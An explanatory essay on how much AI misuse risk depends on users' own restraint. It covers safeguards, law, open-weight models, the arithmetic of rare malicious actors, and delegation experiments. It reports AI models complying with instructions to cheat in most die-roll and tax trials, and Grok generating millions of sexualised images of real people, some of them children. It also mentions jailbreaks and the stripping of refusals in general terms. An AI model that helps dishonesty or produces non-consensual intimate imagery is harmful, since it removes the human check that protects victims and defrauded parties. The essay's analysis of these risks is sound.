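# AI safety that depends on the voluntary restraint of individual users

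## Which AI risks are held down by users' own choices

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer technical questions, generate images and carry out tasks for people. People can use each of these abilities to cause harm, so part of AI safety concerns the users. Some risks stay low because a company or government has made the harm hard to cause, and others because people who could cause it choose not to, even though nothing technical would prevent them. This choice is voluntary restraint. It is easy to overlook because a harm that nobody attempts leaves no record.

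AI risks can be sorted by what would stop a person who decided to do harm. That person may be a user, who gives instructions to an AI system, or an operator, who sets one up and runs it, for themselves or for others. A technical safeguard might block the attempt, the law might punish it, or the task might prove too difficult even with the system's help. If nothing would stop them, the harm is absent only because they have not decided to do it.

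### Safeguards, law, difficulty and restraint

In *The Constitution of Code* (1997), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig distinguished rules from barriers on the early internet. He argued that law and social norms both work by threatening to punish people after they break a rule, with police and courts enforcing the law and neighbours and busybodies enforcing norms. A brick wall blocks people's view without any threat. Software can work the same way, since a person without the password cannot log in even if they are willing to risk punishment.

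Law therefore mostly produces restraint rather than replacing the need for it. A statute against fraud gives a person with a capable model a reason not to write a fraudulent email, but leaves them just as able to write one. That reason influences only people who know the rule, expect to get caught and care about the penalty.

Legislators can also make the builders of a technology put the barrier in, which Lessig called indirect regulation. His example was the US Digital Telephony Act of 1994, which required telephone companies to choose network designs that the police could tap. The EU did this for AI-made sexual images in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems intended to produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against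 it. When a user asks a compliant image generator for such material, it refuses, so the law takes effect before any court is involved.

Difficulty is the control that people most often mistake for restraint, because in both cases no harm occurs. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and he suspects that the two tend not to occur together. Someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable career and a lot to lose, while the person who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and discipline. He names some exceptions, including the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. But none of the attackers he lists used a contagious agent, which he puts down to lack of ability.

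The negative correlation between the ability and the desire to cause harm is a conjecture based on a few famous cases, but the concern about AI doesn't depend on it. If even part of today's safety comes from people being unable to cause the harm they want to, a tool that gives them the ability removes that part, even if nobody's values change. A low rate of harm is therefore evidence of restraint only where the harm was already easy to cause.

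The four answers also depend on the user. Lessig remarked that Superman might choose whether to see through a wall, and a hacker whether to log in without a password. Similarly, a safeguard that an expert can remove in an afternoon will stop most people, but the expert can choose whether to leave it in place. The question therefore has to be about a particular person, because it has no single answer for users in general.

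### Models, safeguards and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Control over a model depends mostly on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on a company's computers. Users reach it through an app or through an interface that lets their own software send it requests, and the company can monitor use, refuse requests and ban users. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

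Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month.

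Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train refusals into the model by rewarding it for declining harmful requests, then collecting attacks that get past the refusals and training it against those too. A jailbreak is an input that still gets an answer the model was trained to refuse. Filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring means checking for signs of misuse across a user's activity, so that the company can warn the user or close the account.

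Companies combine these safeguards because each one can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a crowd-sourced exercise that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. An earlier update in the same series (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. Layering safeguards cuts misuse of hosted models a good deal but does not prevent it entirely.

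A usage policy is the set of rules a user accepts to get access. Unless something enforces the rules, they depend on users keeping their promise. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include the sentence "We assume the very best of our users" and, shortly after, a warning that people who break the rules may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation.

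Agents are AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. With the right tools and passwords, an agent can browse the web, send messages, run code or move money. Two controls are specific to agents. Sandboxing limits what an agent can do, for instance by blocking it from posting online or editing files. A "human in the loop" approves or overrides its decisions. Bengio and colleagues point out that a sandbox is no use when the job requires acting in the world, and that human reviewers tend to trust the machine more than they should.

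### Six situations

The table below applies this question to six situations. Ordinary criminal law, such as laws against fraud or violence, covers all of them, so the third column lists only what else applies.

| Situation | Technical control | Law beyond ordinary crime | Left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Refusals, filters, monitoring, bans | EU and UK duties on the company over illegal sexual material | Not hunting for a jailbreak; not putting harmless-looking answers to harmful use |
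| Business building on a hosted model | The model's own safeguards, plus any the business adds | EU duties on professional users; licensing rules for fields such as medicine | Being honest about the purpose; reviewing the output properly |
| Downloaded model | Refusals in the weights, which the user can remove | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Nearly everything, including whether the refusals stay |
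| Agent with access to accounts | The model's safeguards; a sandbox or spending limit if someone sets one | Rules of the field the agent acts in | How much access to give, and how closely to watch |
| Openly available biological design tool | Usually none | Bans on biological weapons | Whether to seek a dangerous design, and whether to make it |
| Sharing a safety-stripped model | Hosting sites can take copies down | UK offences and EU rules on tools for abusive sexual images | Whether to publish it, and for whom |

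Hosted chatbots depend least on users' restraint, and the law now puts pressure on the companies that run them. The UK's new crime legislation requires AI chatbots to protect users from illegal content such as sexual deepfakes, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). Yet much misuse looks innocent to the company. OpenAI prohibits academic dishonesty, for example, but an essay written for a student to hand in may be identical to one written for a teacher to use as a model answer. No filter can detect what the person will do with it. The same is true of a persuasive letter or a list of a building's weak points. When only the user's purpose separates good use from bad, the policy depends on users choosing to follow it.

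OpenAI's record of policy changes shows that in October 2022 it stopped making businesses that build on its hosted models wait for approval of their applications. In November it dropped the registration requirement and turned to monitoring for violations. In Lessig's terms, these changes replaced a wall with a threat. Since November 2026, OpenAI has again required prior approval, but only for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

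For uses that affect people's health, money, housing or jobs, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone relies on it. This rule is sensible but hard to check from outside. Anthropic may be able to see the request and the reply, but these don't show whether a doctor at the clinic read the reply before signing.

EU law treats a clinic that uses AI differently from a private citizen who does. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Duties on deployers therefore don't apply to private users. This exception affects even the ban on AI-made intimate images, because the part of the ban that covers use applies to deployers. Someone who makes such an image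 for private reasons seems to fall outside it, which leaves the matter to national criminal law. The EU expressly allows prosecution under such law.

Anthropic explicitly holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* bars users of its ChatGPT agent from automating share trading, and from letting it decide about credit, employment or housing without a human involved. Such rules matter most after the account's owner has given the agent the login, when it already has technical access.

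Downloading a model removes most of the remaining barriers. Filters are separate programs, so a person who runs the model can leave them out, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody can centrally monitor what happens on private machines. The trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove those too, though Bengio and colleagues point out that many lack the "skill or incentive" to do so. Lack of skill is a practical barrier, and it is shrinking. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that a job that once took a senior data scientist now takes an ordinary laptop, and that thousands of altered models are already available. Lack of incentive is closer to restraint, and safety depends on it more as the skill barrier weakens.

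Licences do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

Biological design tools are models trained on data about genes and proteins. Researchers use them to propose new sequences for medicines and other uses. Only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the larger report of the same name. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

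The next possible safeguard is the supplier from whom a customer orders the genetic material. Amodei reports that as of January 2026 no US federal rule required suppliers to screen such orders, and that in one study 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. So neither the AI tool nor the supplier does much to prevent misuse. The main remaining barriers are that the laboratory work is difficult and that few people want to do it. We can't tell from the absence of a disaster so far how much each contributes.

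A safety-stripped model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Sharing one differs from the other five situations because the publisher may intend no harm and may never learn who uses it. Hosting sites can delete copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

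The law has begun to cover the altered tool itself, but only in one area. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made for creating child sexual abuse images. In July 2026 the official text still marked this section as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison. The law firm Lawtons gives a maximum of three years for making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people.

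Unusually, these offences apply before anyone has used the tool to hurt someone. They do not cover text models that will discuss anything, and a blanket ban on those could restrict legitimate work. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help with cybersecurity research. The European Union asks suppliers to guard against foreseeable ways of bypassing their safeguards "without significant technical modification", but removing a model's refusals may well count as significant. The original developer's duty to prevent misuse would then end at roughly the point where someone starts altering the model. A person who publishes an altered image model under their own name might legally become a supplier, even if they charge nothing.

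### Careless users

The question so far has assumed that someone decides to do harm, but carelessness also causes much harm. For careless people, the better question is what would prevent the damage if they stopped paying attention, and the answers are different. Threats of punishment are much less effective, because people who don't see the danger don't weigh the penalty. Good intentions, which rule out deliberate harm, do little to prevent accidental harm. Prevention then depends on users making the effort to read the output, limit the agent's access, and test the model again after changing it.

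Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards by training it further for their own purposes. Standard tests often failed to detect the loss, so the operator of such a model may go on believing that the safeguards work.

European law is less strict about carelessness than about malice, and on one point it is now less strict than before. The ban on abusive sexual images does not cover images generated by accident. The same European Union regulation also changed organisations' duty to train their staff in the use of AI, from ensuring that staff understand the systems well enough to taking measures to support that understanding. Legislators made this change because of the burden on smaller firms.

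When a model controls machinery that could injure someone, Anthropic requires the equipment, or a controller independent of the model, to enforce limits on things like speed, force and dose. These limits work even when the operator isn't paying attention, which makes them the most reliable protection against inattention. But the operator has to install them, and Anthropic largely has to take the operator's word that this was done.

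## How a few unrestrained people matter among many

A single careless or malicious user is enough to cause some harms. If one person can start an epidemic, everyone else's restraint does not prevent it. The risk then depends on how many people have the means and how each is likely to behave.

### The chance that at least one person causes a disaster

Suppose that N people have access to something dangerous, and that each has the same probability, p, of causing a disaster with it over some period, such as ten years. The probability that a particular person causes no disaster is 1 − p. If people act independently of one another, the probability that none of them causes one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one disaster, P, is the remainder:

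P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When each person's chance of causing a disaster (p) is very small, the chance of at least one disaster (P) depends almost entirely on N × p, the average number of disasters to expect from N people. Giving access to twice as many people therefore adds about as much risk as doubling everyone's p.

In *Who would destroy the world?* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2016), Émile Torres imagined a future Earth with 10 billion people, 500 of whom have a "doomsday button". Each of the 500 has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that nobody presses one in a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of disaster is about 99%. Torres concluded that if such technologies spread widely, error could become a greater threat than terrorism.

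Torres also described two imaginary worlds to show why p matters as well as N. In one, nearly everyone has access to world-destroying weapons, but the inhabitants are peaceful. In the other, there is a single such weapon and only a quarter of the population can reach it, but the inhabitants are psychopaths. The peaceful world is safer, despite its weapons. People who rely on voluntary restraint are assuming that the real world is similar to the peaceful one.

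In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos extended the formula to cover multiple years. He treated p as a yearly probability, so the chance of getting through y years without a disaster is (1 − p)^(N × y). Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 / (N × p) years. To estimate N for biotechnology, he counted the people who had published scientific papers on genetic techniques over eight years and found about 180,000 with five or more. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the same equation to that number. If each of the 180,000 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years.

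Publishing papers on genetics is a long way from being able to build such a plague, and Sotos notes that far fewer people engineer organisms. The calculation is better evidence of how quickly small probabilities add up than of how large the danger is.

### Willingness and success

For deliberate harm, p = w × s, where w is the share of people willing to cause the disaster and s is the chance that a willing person succeeds. Voluntary restraint keeps w low, while safeguards and the difficulty of the task keep s low.

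Suppose a million people have access to a capable AI model and ten of them, or one in 100,000, are willing to cause a catastrophe. If each of the ten has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If a better model raises each person's chance to 20%, the risk rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89.3%, even though nobody's values have changed and the other 999,990 people are still harmless.

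These inputs are illustrative, as are the others in the table.

| Willing people among a million | Risk if each has a 1% chance of success | Risk if each has a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 89.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 67.2% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 20.0% |

Suppose someone persuaded five of ten willing people to give up the idea. If each person is unlikely to succeed, this roughly halves the risk that anyone does. If each has a 20% chance, the remaining five still produce a risk of 67%, because only one of them needs to succeed.

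Keeping the risk near 1% at that success rate would require fewer than one willing person in 20 million. A group of a million would then have only about a one-in-twenty chance of containing a willing person, and that person would have a four-in-five chance of failing. It is hard to think of any education, persuasion or deterrence that works so reliably.

The argument so far applies to harms where one success is a catastrophe. But many people already commit fraud, harass others and make fake intimate images, so the damage from these harms depends on how many people succeed. That number is on average N × w × s, so halving the number of willing people halves it. Restraint therefore does much more to reduce common, limited harms than to rule out rare, enormous ones.

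The formula also gives everyone the same p, though real people differ greatly. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives an example in which 2,755 organisations each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating an end-times plague, and the median survival time is 251 years. If just one of them instead has a 15% yearly chance, the median falls to 4.2 years. The risk can therefore be high even when average restraint is high, and it comes mostly from the least restrained.

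### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this reasoning into a general claim about technology and asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagined instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

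In this "easy nukes" case, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that people would have destroyed many cities, whether out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. They are the most extreme part of the willing minority, the small share of people who would cause serious harm if they could. He argues that such people exist because human characters and circumstances vary so much that, for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and would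 not be deterred even if they knew the police would catch them. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with three features:

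- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

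Devastation means harm at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes, some of which arise between rival states, only "easy nukes" depends on individual restraint. It requires a technology that is both destructive and easy to use, though greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. He compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the project produced one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, but a single successful team could kill billions if it produced a biological agent that can do so from one release.

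He doubts that making people better would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person, hundreds, or many thousands for a new technology to lead to devastation. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the residual helps only when the true threshold lies between the old number and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 5% to 10% of a range spanning three to six orders of magnitude.

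An exception is the early years of a technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those specialists more closely could then make a real difference and allow time for other measures. Bostrom's more general remedy is far more surveillance and stronger global governance. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

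### Well-meaning people who decide separately

Restraint can also fail in a group with no careless or malicious members. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. Each person decides by their own estimate of the consequences. Some estimates will be too optimistic, and the most optimistic person is the one who acts. A larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates the benefits enough to take a harmful step. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

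In the mathematical version, the step has a true value, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each person estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the probability that one person wrongly decides to act, the probability that at least one of N people does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then wrongly decides to act about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

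Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Similarly, many people can publish an AI model with its safeguards removed. Those who do are the ones who think the benefits outweigh the harm, and nobody can recall the model if they are wrong.

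The proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity", is that people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They might pool their information, defer to existing laws or hold a vote. If they cannot communicate, they can require a wider margin before acting. In one version of the model, each person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two people, or 1 when there are four. This remedy is itself a form of voluntary restraint, and it works only if people recognise the situation they are in.

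Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, and most people with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, argues that the historical record favours people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may be more memorable than the failures. They add that people in the past may have been too deferential to authority, in which case the curse would have offset that deference.

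Institutions already limit the problem in many fields. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he expected future AI to be all three. An altered model posted online goes through no further testing before people use it.

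### How well the arithmetic holds

Real attempts are not independent. If all the willing people rely on the same model and it gives them the same mistaken advice, they all fail. In the earlier example, ten people each had a 20% chance of success. If there is instead a 50% chance that the method works for nobody and a 50% chance that each person succeeds with 40% probability, the average is still 20%, but the risk of at least one success falls from 89% to about 50%. A shared obstacle therefore protects better than the simple formula implies. But success can also spread. Bostrom expects that a first attack would give others the idea, and thousands of people can copy a jailbreak one person has found.

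A serious attack also takes several steps, any of which can fail. If there are five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. This helps explain why s has been low, but s may not stay low, because help at every step compounds. If help raises the chance at each step to 80%, the overall chance rises to 33%. With ten willing people, the risk of at least one success then rises from 27% to 98%.

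Many attacks also need several people. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they point out that a lone individual can do much less than a group, whose members usually have to share the motive. Few ideologies could supply that motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman's candidates are apocalyptic movements that hope for a better world after this one, extreme environmentalism, and a strict version of the view that morality means minimising suffering.

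The ambitions of such groups have so far greatly exceeded their abilities, and Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of terrorists causing harm on this scale "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. If only groups can succeed, N should be the number of capable groups, which are far rarer than willing individuals. But Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that advances such as AI may lower the barriers considerably. If an AI system can do the work of the other group members, N should again be the number of willing individuals.

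Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that few people would want human extinction even if they could bring it about, because they would have to want to die and want everyone else to die. That excludes most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. The argument is little reassurance about catastrophes short of extinction, because someone could want to kill a million people without wanting to die or wanting everyone else to die. Torres thinks the most numerous potential attackers are people with private grievances, such as school shooters, who have so far lacked the means to do more harm.

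Defences can also improve, which reduces N, because Sotos counts people as able to end civilisation only if existing defences would not stop them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes the broader point that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire, for example, is much easier to deal with where there are fire-resistant materials, firefighters and safety laws. Sotos is less hopeful about biology, where each new pathogen might need its own treatment, which people would have to develop, manufacture and distribute before the disease took hold. He concedes that neither N nor p is likely to stay constant, which is a reason not to take forecasts over centuries literally.

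The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, one of the three philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and found none. Hanson also worried that extreme and unlikely scenarios lead to bad policy.

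This record is good evidence that s has stayed low for people acting alone. It is weaker evidence about w, because people who wanted to do more damage may have lacked the means, and because the record ends before capable AI was available. In January 2026, Amodei reported that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened on a large scale, though the case he mentions was state-sponsored espionage, not the work of a lone attacker.

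Nielsen illustrates why a safe past may not be reassuring by imagining a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would have little reason to fear it until they understood enough chemistry to start a fire, which could then spread across the sand and consume everything in its path. Nielsen says that nobody can test Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop. He calls its rough opposite the "Friendly World Hypothesis".

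Amodei calls people's possible reluctance to use biological weapons the best objection to his fears about them. An attacker might catch the disease, could not easily choose the victims, and would need months of patience, which most disturbed people lack. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once the means become widely available. But he considers this reluctance flimsy protection, since some terrorists are patient and a motive has to arise only once. He sees a serious risk across millions of people and a few years.

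Nobody has reliably measured what share of people would be willing to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a judgement of what is plausible. An earlier model by the researcher Joshua Cooper, which Sotos builds on, assumed that each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a deadly biological agent. Records of rule-breaking on chatbots are a poor substitute, because most people who break a usage policy have no wish to cause a catastrophe. The risk depends heavily on the share who are willing, so estimates that all sound tiny can support opposite decisions about who should have access. With a million users and a 20% chance of success for each willing person, the risk is about 89% if one person in 100,000 is willing, 20% if it is one in a million, and 2% if it is one in ten million.

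## What keeps most people from misusing AI

The share of people willing to cause harm can change. Whether someone misuses a tool depends on their conscience, what other people would think of them, the punishment they expect, and how much work the harm takes. AI could change all four, but it doesn't weaken every one.

Tedium may keep people from doing a task they are able to do. This is a weak form of restraint, because it can disappear once software does the tedious part.

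### Conscience and other people's opinions

People pass up many chances to gain by cheating because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as cheats. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this reluctance persists when a machine does the cheating. In a task behavioural scientists have used for years, each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported the results and earned one US cent per point reported. Someone who reported a six every time earned 60 cents, whatever the dice showed.

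In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple computer program report them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| How participants reported the rolls | What a participant had to do to cheat | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Enter a false number | About 95% |
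| By writing rules for the program | State which false number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing data to train the program | Pick an example in which the reports were too high | About 50% |
| By setting the program's goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

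Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how openly a person has to state the lie. Someone writing rules must specify that a two should be reported as a six, while someone turning a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program and never think of it as cheating. But honesty also fell among the people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating a task seems to loosen people's standards somewhat even when they have to say exactly what they want.

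The 15% figure includes only participants who chose the most accurate of the dial's seven settings. Someone who moved the dial one notch away from it may not have thought of this as lying. That fits the explanation, but it also means we shouldn't conclude that 85% of people knowingly cheat when a machine gives them cover.

Two further studies came closer to the way people use chatbots. In one, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and an AI model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more than they asked people to. In the other, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had a human assistant or a machine declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than human assistants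 (85.0%).

Human and AI assistants differed much more in their behavior than in the instructions they received. When told to cheat as much as possible, human assistants complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. The AI models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old.

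This result matters more for safety than the small differences in what people asked for. A person who needs an accomplice has to find someone whose conscience allows them to help, and many people refuse. An AI model that complies removes that check without changing the first person's values. Amodei similarly argues that governments need people to carry out repressive orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be.

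Developers can restore some of this check on dishonesty. Köbis and colleagues tried adding reminders to the models' instructions, from a general statement about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best, particularly when it came at the end of the user's own message. General reminders had much less effect on the three newer models. But developers can't write a separate ban for every kind of dishonesty, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

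The die-roll task, played for 60 cents, predicts some real behaviour, including fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. Those are minor wrongs with no obvious victim, and many people who would misreport a die roll would never hurt anyone, so the experiments are poor evidence about violence. They are better evidence about harms that a person can cause with a vague instruction. Köbis and colleagues give the example of a rental pricing program, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that fixed prices unlawfully. A landlord could benefit from it without proposing a conspiracy, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon usually has to say so, or at least know it.

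People who delegated to artificial agents became more cooperative in the collective risk dilemma, a game in which players lose out together unless they put enough into a common fund, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. But the same paper cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person. Whether delegation makes people behave worse seems to depend on the situation and on how they give the instructions. Designers control some of this, and could avoid dials that let users ask for profit without asking how the machine will make it.

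Other people's disapproval also reinforces conscience, but only when those people object to the misuse. Crest Advisory (2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales and found that about a quarter either accepted or felt neutral about making, viewing, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Most respondents objected, but someone looking for friends who wouldn't mind could probably find them.

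Teenagers' views are similarly mixed. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* describes a 2026 survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the non-profit Common Sense Media. Among those who had come across AI-made sexual content, 82% said that making a sexual deepfake of someone without permission should be illegal. Yet nearly a quarter of the same group thought fake nudes were less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". Someone who believes that has little reason to feel guilty about making them, even if they know the rule.

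### When harm takes almost no effort

Sexual deepfakes are the best available test of how well conscience and norms restrain people when almost nothing else does. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) breaks the older process of making and sharing one into four steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining pictures of the target, generating the fake in private, and posting it somewhere else. A person could lose interest or reconsider at any step.

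Even so, few adults admit to abusing people with sexual deepfakes. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) found that 1.8% of people surveyed in ten countries reported such behaviour. In a later survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US by Umbach and other researchers, 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes without consent (Hedrih, 2026, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*). The figure was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. The combined figure appears to give the US more weight because of its larger population. The two surveys covered different countries, so the higher combined figure in the later one doesn't show that the behaviour has become more common.

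Among the American teenagers, 8% said they had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). That question was broader because it wasn't limited to content about real people who hadn't agreed. But nearly two-thirds of the teenagers who had made such content, or knew someone who had, said it involved a friend, an ex, a classmate or someone else they knew. All these figures rely on people admitting to something shameful and often illegal, so the true rates may well be higher.

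If 3% of adults misuse AI to harm others, conscience and norms have been effective for the other 97%. But in a country with 50 million adults, 3% is 1.5 million people, so this restraint is far from enough to protect the victims.

Roughly a quarter of people in England and Wales didn't object to at least some of this conduct, but only 6% of British adults reported making, sharing or threatening to share the images. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of those who refrain aren't held back by moral objections. They may have no interest in such images, or may never have taken the trouble to make them, and an easier tool would matter most to the second group.

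The motives in Hedrih's account support this reading. People who made the images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and those who shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke. Some 22% of makers and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy the target's reputation. But curiosity and showing off are weak motives, and a small obstacle can deter people who have them. A 17-year-old in one of Common Sense Media's discussion groups described the appeal of the tools as "no hurdles".

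In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI removed nearly all the hurdles to one kind of misuse by letting its chatbot, Grok, edit images. Grok is built into X, the social network formerly called Twitter. With a single reply to a stranger's photo, a user could ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and the result would appear publicly under the original post.

On 31 December, Musk posted an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The article estimates that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total number of sexualised images at just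 over three million, including more than 23,000 of children.

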